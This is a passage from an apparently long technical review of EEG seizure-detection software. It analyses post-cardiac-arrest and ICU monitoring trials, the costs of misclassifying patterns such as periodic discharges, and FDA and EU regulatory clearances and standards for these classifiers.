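About 79% of the patients had GPDs. If treatment lowers the chance of a good outcome by 6 points in that group and raises it by 30 points in the rest, the net effect is

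0.21 × 30 − 0.79 × 6 ≈ 1.6 points

which is close to the two points that the trial found. A harmful effect and a helpful one may have cancelled out.

The evidence for this reading is weak. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as six of 20 against none of 16 about 2% of the time, and the researchers chose this comparison after seeing earlier findings that pointed the same way. The treated group also had a higher proportion of patients with a continuous background (64% against 48%), and every good outcome in the trial occurred in such patients. Ruijter and colleagues draw no conclusion from the subgroups.

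However, there is a biological argument for the split. GPDs after cardiac arrest usually start slowly and speed up over hours, whereas seizures in status epilepticus develop within seconds. Several studies suggest that these GPDs directly reflect severe brain damage from lack of oxygen. If so, drugs that suppress them would not repair the damage.

None of the 75 patients in the bottom row of the table, who had an interrupted or suppressed background, recovered well, regardless of pattern or treatment. *Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns and Seizures in Hypoxic–Ischemic Encephalopathy* (2025), a review, likewise advises basing treatment on the background as well as the seizure burden. Seizures on a continuous background of normal voltage may respond to prolonged treatment, while aggressive treatment won't help when the background is suppressed. This matters for classifier design because a six-way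 classifier reports the pattern but not the background.

TELSTAR also gives a practical reason for faster EEG reading. Of 354 patients whose EEG activity appeared eligible, 72 missed the trial because nobody interpreted their recordings quickly enough, although hospital staff checked them every three hours.

### The trial now under way

TELSTAR-2 tests treatment in the patients who seemed to benefit. According to MedPath's *Treatment of ELectroencephalographic STatus Epilepticus After Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation-2 (TELSTAR-2)*, the trial plans to enrol 150 comatose patients whose EEG meets the criteria for definite or possible status epilepticus, excluding those whose earlier background indicated extensive irreversible injury. One group receives drugs in steps, with the next step started within 30 minutes if the last one fails. The other receives standard care without antiseizure treatment.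 The main outcome is recovery at six months.

The trial began recruiting in April 2025, according to the European trials listing CTIS, and its estimated completion date is December 2029, according to WhichTrial's copy of the registry entry. The case for the trial rests partly on subgroup results from TELSTAR. *Features, Outcome, and Treatment of Postanoxic Status Epilepticus* (2025), a pooled analysis of three cohorts, also interprets those results as a sign that prolonged treatment may help true status epilepticus.

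A trial with 75 patients in each group would almost certainly detect a difference as large as 30% good outcomes versus none. If treatment raised good outcomes from 10% to 20%, a trial that only compared good with poor outcomes would detect the improvement only about 40% of the time. TELSTAR-2 will compare the whole range of recovery scores, which should raise that chance.

### CERTA: finding more seizures

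Longer EEG recording finds more seizures, and large observational studies suggested that it also saves lives. In one study of 40,000 patients, 25% of those with continuous EEG died in hospital, compared with 39% of those with routine EEG. *Continuous vs Routine Electroencephalogram in Critically Ill Adults With Altered Consciousness* (Rossetti, Schindler and colleagues, 2020) reports the CERTA trial, which tested this at four Swiss hospitals by randomly assigning patients with impaired consciousness to one continuous recording of 30 to 48 hours or two routine recordings of 20 to 30 minutes.

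| | Continuous EEG | Routine EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Died within six months | 89 of 182 (48.9%) | 88 of 182 (48.4%) |
| Seizures or status epilepticus found | 29 of 185 (15.7%) | 8 of 183 (4.4%) |
| Change in antiseizure drugs | 39 of 185 (21.1%) | 21 of 183 (11.5%) |

Continuous recording detected seizures in more than three times as many patients as routine recording, and doctors changed treatment more often, but mortality was the same. Among survivors, disability worsened by 0.65 points less on the Rankin scale in the routine group. That difference could be due to chance or to harm from the extra drugs.

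CERTA could easily have missed a real benefit, however. Rossetti and colleagues planned for a fall in mortality of 14 percentage points, taken from the observational study. Continuous EEG found seizures in only 11 points more patients. If every one of those extra patients would have died, and treatment had saved them all, mortality would still have fallen by less than 14 points. A more realistic assumption is that half of them would die and that treatment saves a third of those, which gives

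0.113 × 0.484 × ⅓ ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 points. Rossetti and colleagues calculate that detecting a four-point difference would take 4,872 patients. On the same formula, 1.8 points would take about 24,000.

The trial also excluded patients with a seizure in the previous 36 hours or status epilepticus in the previous 96 hours, because its investigators thought it unethical to deny them continuous monitoring. It therefore shows little about the patients in whom monitoring finds the most seizures.

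The result shows that the earlier comparisons were unreliable. A 14-point advantage in the observational data disappeared under random assignment, so it presumably arose because hospitals choose continuous EEG for patients with better prospects or because better-equipped hospitals offer it. The figures for length of stay and recovery in the retrospective SAFER-EEG study may be biased in the same way.

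Long EEG recording may detect few seizures in some patients. *Continuous Versus Routine EEG in Critically Ill Patients Without Primary Neurologic Condition* (Lepeu, Novy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 76 CERTA patients whose confusion or coma came from sepsis, metabolic problems, drugs or similar causes. Doctors had suspected seizures in 95% of them, but neither continuous nor routine EEG detected any. Nearly half of the patients had rhythmic or periodic patterns.

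Finding none in 76 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, so most of a detector's alerts in such patients would probably be false. In 2025, Limotai and colleagues published a second randomised trial, which examined continuous EEG read remotely by specialists. Lepeu and colleagues cite it among the evidence that longer recording finds more seizures, but describe the effect on outcomes as debated.

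### ANSeR: an algorithm at the cot side

In the ANSeR trial, reported in *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition*, Pavel, Rennie and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 264 newborns at risk of seizures to EEG monitoring with or without a seizure-detection algorithm's output on the bedside screen. They analysed data from 258 of the newborns.

| | With the algorithm | Without it |
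|---|---|---|
| Newborns with seizures on EEG | 32 of 128 | 38 of 130 |
| Staff recognised a newborn with seizures | 81% | 89% |
| Staff correctly cleared a newborn without them | 84% | 89% |
| Seizure hours that staff identified | 177 of 268 (66%) | 177 of 391 (45%) |
| Newborns with seizures who got at least one inappropriate antiseizure drug | 38% | 32% |

The algorithm did not help staff to decide which babies had seizures, and the differences in the second and third rows could be chance. Staff found 177 seizure hours in both groups, but this was a larger share of the total in the algorithm group, by 21 percentage points, because those babies had fewer seizure hours. Pavel and colleagues present this difference as the algorithm's main benefit. Earlier treatment might have shortened seizures in the algorithm group, or those babies might have had less severe disease by chance.

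Better timing of detection did not reduce inappropriate drug use. The trial measured seizure recognition, so it can't show whether the babies developed better, and cohort studies conflict on how much seizures matter for development. In *Seizure burden and neurodevelopmental outcome in neonates with hypoxic–ischemic encephalopathy*, a study of 47 newborns with brain injury from lack of oxygen, a total of more than 40 minutes of seizures was associated with abnormal development, independent of how abnormal the EEG looked at 24 hours. *The future is in the background* (2025) found that seizure burden explained only 1 to 2% of the variation in later epilepsy. About half of the children with severely abnormal EEG backgrounds developed epilepsy, compared with 18.5% of those who had had seizures in hospital.

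### What a wrong label costs

The trials leave doctors to weigh a false alarm against a missed seizure without good figures for either. The logic is still useful for setting a classifier's threshold. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who really has harmful seizures, and H the harm of giving the same treatment to one who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile on average when the probability of seizure exceeds

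H / (H + B)

The harm, H, depends mostly on which drug is given next. For an antiseizure drug that barely sedates, H is small. If it is a tenth of B, treatment makes sense above a probability of about 9%. An anaesthetic drip may require a breathing tube, lower the blood pressure and mask neurological signs for days. If H equals B, the threshold is 50%. These ratios are invented, but they show why one alert shouldn't trigger both treatments. In Parvizi and colleagues' 2025 study, 26% of Clarity's alerts were for status epilepticus. On these assumptions, such an alert would justify the first drug and a prompt expert reading, but not an anaesthetic.

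H is also smaller in a patient already on a ventilator and sedated for other reasons, so a hospital could reasonably use different thresholds for a drowsy patient in the emergency department and a sedated one in intensive care.

TELSTAR probably understates the harms of treatment, because Ruijter and colleagues did not systematically record less serious complications such as low blood pressure. Its control patients also received many sedatives.

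The harm from a missed seizure depends on how long it goes unnoticed. Zafar and colleagues found that activity in the worst 12 hours predicted outcome better than total activity over three days, which suggests that a classifier should above all detect long stretches of activity. Missing one brief seizure probably does little harm if monitoring continues. A false "no seizure" that leads the team to remove the electrodes could do much more, because nobody will see any later seizure on the EEG.

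Of all the classification errors, confusing GPDs with seizures changes treatment the most. After cardiac arrest, a patient whose GPDs are mislabeled as seizures could be sedated for days, which brought no benefit in TELSTAR and may have done harm. If status epilepticus is mislabeled as GPDs, the team could withhold treatment from one of the few patients who might recover.

TELSTAR's findings can't be carried over to periodic discharges with other causes. LPDs after a stroke or with a brain infection carry a high risk of seizures, and reasonable responses include longer recording, a search for subtle twitching, and a trial of a non-sedating drug. A classifier that uses only the EEG gives a pattern the same label whether the patient has had a cardiac arrest or has kidney failure. The display would be more useful to clinicians if it showed the diagnosis, the discharge frequency and the EEG background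 beside the label.

Burden figures can also cause harm if doctors use them to predict outcomes. In TELSTAR, 77% of patients died after doctors withdrew life support, although the Dutch guidelines the hospitals followed did not use recent EEG patterns in that decision. If a screen shows a 90% epileptiform burden next to published curves that link high burden with death, a team could decide to stop treatment, and the patient's death would then seem to confirm the curves.

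Zafar and colleagues propose automated peak burden as a target for trials of suppression. *How many patients do you need?* investigates designs for such trials in people with acute brain injury, using a classifier that labels every two seconds of EEG. With an algorithm, investigators could enrol patients within minutes, which would have helped TELSTAR. But if the algorithm combines four patterns into one measure of burden, the trial could again average a helpful effect with a harmful one. Investigators could avoid this by randomising patients with seizures and patients with periodic discharges separately, and recording the EEG background before treatment starts.

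## What regulators and reporting standards require

A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell EEG software for use on patients in the United States. Most such software goes through the 510(k) process, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company must show that its device has the same intended use as one already on the market, called the predicate, and is about as safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it declares the two "substantially equivalent" and clears the new device for sale. Approval is a separate, more demanding process for the riskiest devices, and companies may not present clearance as approval.

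EEG event-detection software is in class II, the moderate-risk class. *510(k) K223504*, a copy of an FDA record, defines this product type as software that marks spikes, seizures and seizure-like events to help people review long recordings, with all output subject to verification by a qualified user. The definition does not mention periodic discharges.

### Five clearances

In May 2023 the FDA cleared Ceribell's Status Epilepticus Monitor, with Ceribell's own recorder as the predicate (FDA, 2023). In 2024 it cleared version 2.1 of encevis, the Austrian Institute of Technology's program, which had four predicates, including Ceribell's monitor and Persyst 12 (FDA, 2024). On 9 April 2025 it cleared Ceribell's Seizure Detection Software (FDA, 2025) and, in a separate letter, autoSCORE 2.0, the commercial form of SCORE-AI (FDA, 2025). In June 2026 it cleared Ceribell's Neurology Review Software,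 with encevis 2.1 and autoSCORE as predicates (FDA, 2026).

The figures come from the public summaries, which the manufacturers write.

| Software | What it may do | Reference panel | Test sample | Main result | Periodic discharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status Epilepticus Monitor | Diagnose status epilepticus on EEG in adults | Majority of neurologists | 350 patients, 10 with status | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 94% | Not covered |
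| encevis 2.1 | Mark seizures and status epilepticus; display rhythmic and periodic patterns; adults | Six neurologists for seizures in acute care, two for patterns | 81 patients for seizures, 83 recordings for patterns | 71.6% of seizures, 2.0 false detections an hour | Covered, as a displayed measure |
| autoSCORE 2.0 | Mark abnormalities and sort them into four types | Three experts | 80 recordings, none from intensive care | Abnormal recordings: sensitivity 92.6%, specificity 83.3% | Not covered |
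| Seizure Detection Software | Mark possible seizures from age one | Three neurologists, two-thirds majority | 1,701 patients | 93.9% of episodes with at least 10% burden, 0.18 false alarms an hour | Not covered |
| Neurology Review Software | Mark possible epileptiform abnormalities from age one | Three neurologists, two-thirds majority | 1,362 patients | 98.3% of episodes with at least 10% burden, 0.29 false alarms an hour | Not named |

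The wording of a device's intended use matters as much as its performance figures. The Status Epilepticus Monitor is "indicated for the diagnosis of Electrographic Status Epilepticus", and clinicians may use its output as one input in treatment decisions. Ceribell's Seizure Detection Software, by contrast, marks sections that "may correspond to electrographic seizures" to help a qualified person read the EEG. It also sends notifications when seizure burden is high, but these can't replace real-time monitoring by an expert. According to its summary, autoSCORE "cannot detect or classify seizures".

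The wording of the first clearance does not fit well with its product type. Ceribell argues that the monitor's main benefit comes before a neurologist is available, when intensive care staff can start a first-line drug without waiting 12 to 24 hours for a reading. Staff who do this act before the verification takes place.

### How ten patients set the standard

The 350 patients behind the 2023 clearance are almost certainly from Kamousi and colleagues' 2020 validation study. That study had 353 recordings from six hospitals, and the filing also drew on six hospitals and excluded three patients under 18. Kamousi and colleagues found seizures or highly epileptiform patterns in 104 recordings, and the filing has 104 in the matching groups. The ACNS definition of status epilepticus added one case, raising the total from nine to ten. The clearance therefore probably added little evidence from new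 patients.

Ceribell's monitor found all ten cases. The company calculated the confidence interval in three ways, because its usual method, which resamples the data, gives a meaningless interval of 100% to 100% when a program misses nothing. One of the alternatives, the Wilson interval, has a simple lower limit when a program finds all n cases:

n / (n + 1.96²) = 10 / 13.84 ≈ 72%

The encevis filing used this interval to argue for equivalence. Encevis found 19 of 23 cases of status epilepticus (82.6%), which lies within the ranges reported for Ceribell's monitor. Equivalence was easier to show because the study of the predicate was small. If Ceribell had tested 100 cases and found them all, the lower limit would have been 96%, well above 82.6%. AIT acknowledges that the two sets of figures come from different studies with different patients.

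The benefit-risk argument in Ceribell's filing is also open to question. Ceribell rates a missed case of status epilepticus as high in severity but low in overall risk, partly because the patient would be "no worse off" than without the device. This assumes doctors ignore a negative result. If a burden of zero leads them to postpone treatment or a full EEG, the patient is worse off. For false alarms, Ceribell notes that 19 of the 21 recordings contained seizures or other epileptiform activity, for which antiseizure drugs might still help. This is reasonable for a first, lightly sedating drug, but in TELSTAR, aggressively suppressing such patterns after cardiac arrest had no clear benefit.

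### What counts as good enough

The 2025 filing for Ceribell's Seizure Detection Software relies on a much larger test. The recordings came from ordinary use of the headband, with no inclusion or exclusion criteria, and none had been used for training. Ceribell counted seizure episodes at three levels of seizure burden (at least 10%, 50% and 90%). For each level, Ceribell required a lower confidence limit of at least 70% for the share of episodes detected and an upper confidence limit of no more than 0.446 false alarms per hour.

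That ceiling allows 10.7 false alarms a day for each patient. A unit monitoring 20 patients could have 214 a day, or about one every seven minutes, and the software would still pass. The measured rates were far lower. In adults, the software raised 0.134 false alarms per patient per hour at the 10% level and 0.025 at the 90% level, or about 64 and 12 a day in the same unit. It detected 134 of 140 adult episodes at the 10% level and 29 of 31 at the 90% level.

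The FDA does not hold all such software to one numerical limit. Encevis raised 2.0 false detections an hour in acute care, more than four times Ceribell's limit. AIT says it chose a sensitive threshold so that the program would capture the full length of each seizure, which is needed to estimate seizure burden. Ceribell kept the limits of 70% and 0.446 in its filing for Neurology Review Software, although that software has a different target, epileptiform abnormalities.

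Persyst 12, a comparator in the encevis filing, was less sensitive in acute care than in an epilepsy monitoring unit. It found 75 of 97 seizures (77%) in recordings from the monitoring unit, with 10.5 false detections a day, and 41.5% in recordings from intensive and intermediate care, with about six a day. The size of the drop is uncertain because AIT ran both tests of its competitor, and the patients and reference panels differed. Encevis also did worse in acute care, where it found 54% of seizures shorter than a minute and all 19 that lasted at least ten minutes.

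The autoSCORE filing describes false positives as generally more harmful than missed findings, the opposite of the priority in Ceribell's filing. That ranking makes sense for routine EEG, where a wrongly reported spike can lead to a mistaken diagnosis of epilepsy, but not for a monitor meant to catch status epilepticus.

The comparison with the predicate can also favor the new device. Holberg EEG, which makes autoSCORE, counted a recording as positive for epileptiform discharges if encevis marked even one spike. Encevis marked at least one in all 80 recordings, so its specificity was zero. AutoSCORE, which uses a whole-recording threshold, correctly classified 24 of the 31 recordings without such discharges as negative. Requiring encevis to mark more spikes before a recording counted as positive would have made the test fairer.

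All of these filings reduce expert opinion to a consensus or majority, which can change depending on who the readers are, as Alsherbini and colleagues found. Ceribell's two most recent filings rely on three reviewers, and their summaries don't include a figure for how often the three agreed.

### Periodic discharges in the filings

Encevis 2.1 is the only one of the five whose indications for use include periodic patterns. It may calculate and display them, but the user must always check them against the original EEG.

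AIT tested how well encevis detects periodic discharges and rhythmic delta activity, using 83 long EEGs recorded from intensive care patients at two centres. Two neurophysiologists labelled the first minute of each hour in 20-second segments. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.66, and AIT scored encevis only on the segments where they agreed. For periodic discharges, encevis had a sensitivity of 69.7% and a specificity of 95.9%. For rhythmic delta activity, its sensitivity was 91.7% and its specificity was 86.1%.

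The published table of the two readers' labels shows how much this rule left out. At least one reader marked periodic discharges in 2,297 entries, and both did in 1,290 (56%). For rhythmic delta activity, both did in 119 of the 429 entries that at least one reader marked (28%). The sensitivity figures therefore describe the clearer examples, and even among these, encevis missed three in ten periodic discharges.

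Encevis was weaker at distinguishing lateralized from generalized patterns. Of 305 patterns that both readers called lateralized, it displayed 130 (43%) as generalized. The kappa was 0.51. This is a serious limitation for a reader using the display to find LPDs, which carry the highest seizure risk.

Ceribell's Neurology Review Software comes closer to covering these patterns than the company's earlier products. It marks "epileptiform abnormalities", which would ordinarily include periodic discharges, and reports their burden. However, it gives every abnormality the same mark, so a user can't tell from the mark whether the software has found LPDs, GPDs or isolated spikes. The summary doesn't divide the results by pattern either, so a hospital can't tell from the filing how well the software detects each one.

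In September 2026 Ceribell (2026) announced clearance for quantitative EEG trending and amplitude-integrated EEG analysis. The Biotech Times' *Ceribell wins FDA clearance for qEEG trending on its AI platform* (2026), based on the company's announcement, describes three tools for patients ranging from premature newborns to adults in intensive care. A trend display condenses hours of EEG into a plot of how a measurement changes. Amplitude-integrated EEG plots the upper and lower edges of the signal's amplitude as a band. A seizure may appear as a sudden rise in the band, but the reader has to recognise it and confirm it in the raw EEG. Clearance to display these trends doesn't cover software that labels a pattern as a seizure or LPD, which needs its own indication and test.

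### Updating a cleared model

A company normally needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This would be cumbersome for a frequently updated program like Clarity. Under section 515C of the Act, the FDA can clear a predetermined change control plan with the device, and the company may then make the changes described in the plan without another submission. A major departure from the plan requires a new submission, and selling the device without one is illegal.

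The FDA published final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, a plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance is not binding, so companies can meet the legal requirement in other ways.

Ceribell has such a plan for its Seizure Detection Software and, according to *K252070 Ceribell Infant Seizure Detection Software*, for its infant product, which the FDA cleared in November 2025. The plan for the adult and child software covers retraining on more data and optimising the algorithm. Before release, each new version has to meet the previously established acceptance criteria on independent validation data. Ceribell also has to update the manual and notify customers.

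These criteria set a floor for safety, but the floor is well below the performance of the cleared version. Suppose a new version faced the same 346 episodes at the 10% level, and treat the episodes as independent. If it found 75% of them, the lower confidence limit would be

0.75 − 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 346) ≈ 0.70

so it would pass, even though the cleared version found 94%. Its false alarms could also more than double. Ceribell has no commercial reason to release a worse version, and the full plan may contain stricter tests than its public summary. But a hospital that relies on the published figures should ask for new ones with every update.

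Holberg EEG took the simpler course of locking autoSCORE's model in the field, so the program can't learn from the recordings it analyses. The FDA (2024) cleared the first version in January 2024. Version 2.0, which uses the same AI model but also accepts recordings longer than four hours, went through a second 510(k).

### Other FDA guidance, and duties after sale

In its January 2025 draft guidance on lifecycle management of AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks companies to describe their training and test data, performance in subgroups, the information they give users, and how they will watch for falling performance after sale. Where clinicians set the reference standard, the FDA also asks how much they disagree. The encevis filing gives a figure for the disagreement between its two pattern readers.

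EEG classifiers are subject to device regulation in the United States. Congress exempted some decision-support software for health professionals, provided that the user can independently review its reasoning and that it doesn't analyse a medical image or a signal from a signal-acquisition system. EEG is such a signal, so ProtoPMed-EEG would not qualify, however well it explained its answers. A program that matched the text of a finished EEG report to treatment guidelines might qualify. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but the condition on images and signals is in the statute, which guidance can't change.

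After clearance, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA and maintain a quality system. The 2026 clearance letter cites a newer version of the quality rules, which incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. Reports to the FDA probably capture even fewer missed seizures than customer feedback to Ceribell does, because someone usually has to notice the missed seizure and also connect it to harm.

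### European rules

The European Union has regulated this software under its Medical Device Regulation since May 2021. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health (class IIb) or cause death or irreversible harm (class III). A detector of status epilepticus would therefore probably be in class IIb or higher. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess devices in all three classes.

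European law requires the manufacturer to compile a clinical evaluation that supports its claims and to continue it after sale, rather than relying on a single predicate as the 510(k) does. The manufacturer may use data from an equivalent device, but it must justify the comparison. It must also collect data on the device in use and, for class IIb and III devices, update a safety report at least once a year.

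The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Three of them bear directly on EEG classifiers:

- Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and must take account of the setting in which people will use the system.
- The system must automatically record events, so that the manufacturer and hospital can trace problems and monitor its operation.
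- People must be able to oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, resisting automation bias and overriding its output.

The data requirement is hard to interpret when experts disagree. If six experts call a segment LPD and four call it seizure, no label is clearly free of error. A manufacturer could still document who voted, how they split, and how it turned the votes into a label. Representativeness is a more practical obstacle, because a classifier trained at one Boston hospital would need evidence from European patients and equipment, which Degano and colleagues' small Geneva test begins to provide.

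Hospitals must also assign oversight to competent, trained people and keep the logs they control for at least six months. But manufacturers have little evidence from EEG readers to draw on when they design oversight.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and in December 2025 it proposed moving medical devices out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk regime. Under either date, the duties don't yet bind makers of EEG software in December 2026, so device law governs them. The Act also lets a manufacturer define future changes at the first assessment, much like an American change control plan.

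### Reporting standards

Regulators decide what a company may sell, while reporting standards list what researchers should disclose in a paper. The standards don't set a pass mark, and a badly designed study can fully comply with them.

- TRIPOD+AI (2024) asks those who develop or validate a prediction model to report their data, their modelling methods and the model's performance, including calibration, so it fits papers such as SPaRCNet's.
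- STARD-AI (2025) asks for the patients, the source and division of the data, the reference standard and the results of a diagnostic accuracy study, so it fits validations of a finished program, such as the Clarity studies.
- DECIDE-AI (2022), which is unrelated to the headband study called DECIDE, asks how a system worked in its first small-scale clinical use, including who used it, how often they followed its advice and what errors occurred, so it fits the planned start at Cleveland Clinic.
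- CONSORT-AI (2020) asks randomised trials to specify the version of the AI, how they handled poor or missing input, how people interacted with the output and what errors it made, so it fits any successor to the ANSeR trial.

Fuller reporting would have settled how SPaRCNet's developers calculated their confidence intervals and how many votes lay behind Degano and colleagues' labels.

### What the law asks for and what the studies supply

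Ceribell's recent filings each cover over a thousand patients recorded during ordinary hospital care, and they count false alarms per hour. The six-pattern classifiers have no comparable test. However, the academic studies used larger expert panels, compared programs with individual experts and reported each pattern separately. Most of the filings did none of this. Neither American clearance nor publication required evidence that patients recover better, and none of the five filings measured whether readers perform better with the software.

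A company wanting to sell a six-pattern classifier in the United States could probably cite encevis 2.1 as a predicate for displaying periodic and rhythmic patterns to a specialist. Claiming that the classifier's label should guide treatment would be a different intended use. If no suitable predicate existed for that use, the company could apply through De Novo classification, a route for low- or moderate-risk devices, and would have to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

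A company would also have to choose a unit of measurement and a passing score. Ceribell's minimum sensitivity of 70% applies to whole episodes. If a company applied the same minimum to ten-second segments scored against the experts' consensus, the average expert in SPaRCNet's test would fail on all six labels, with sensitivities between 50% and 68%.
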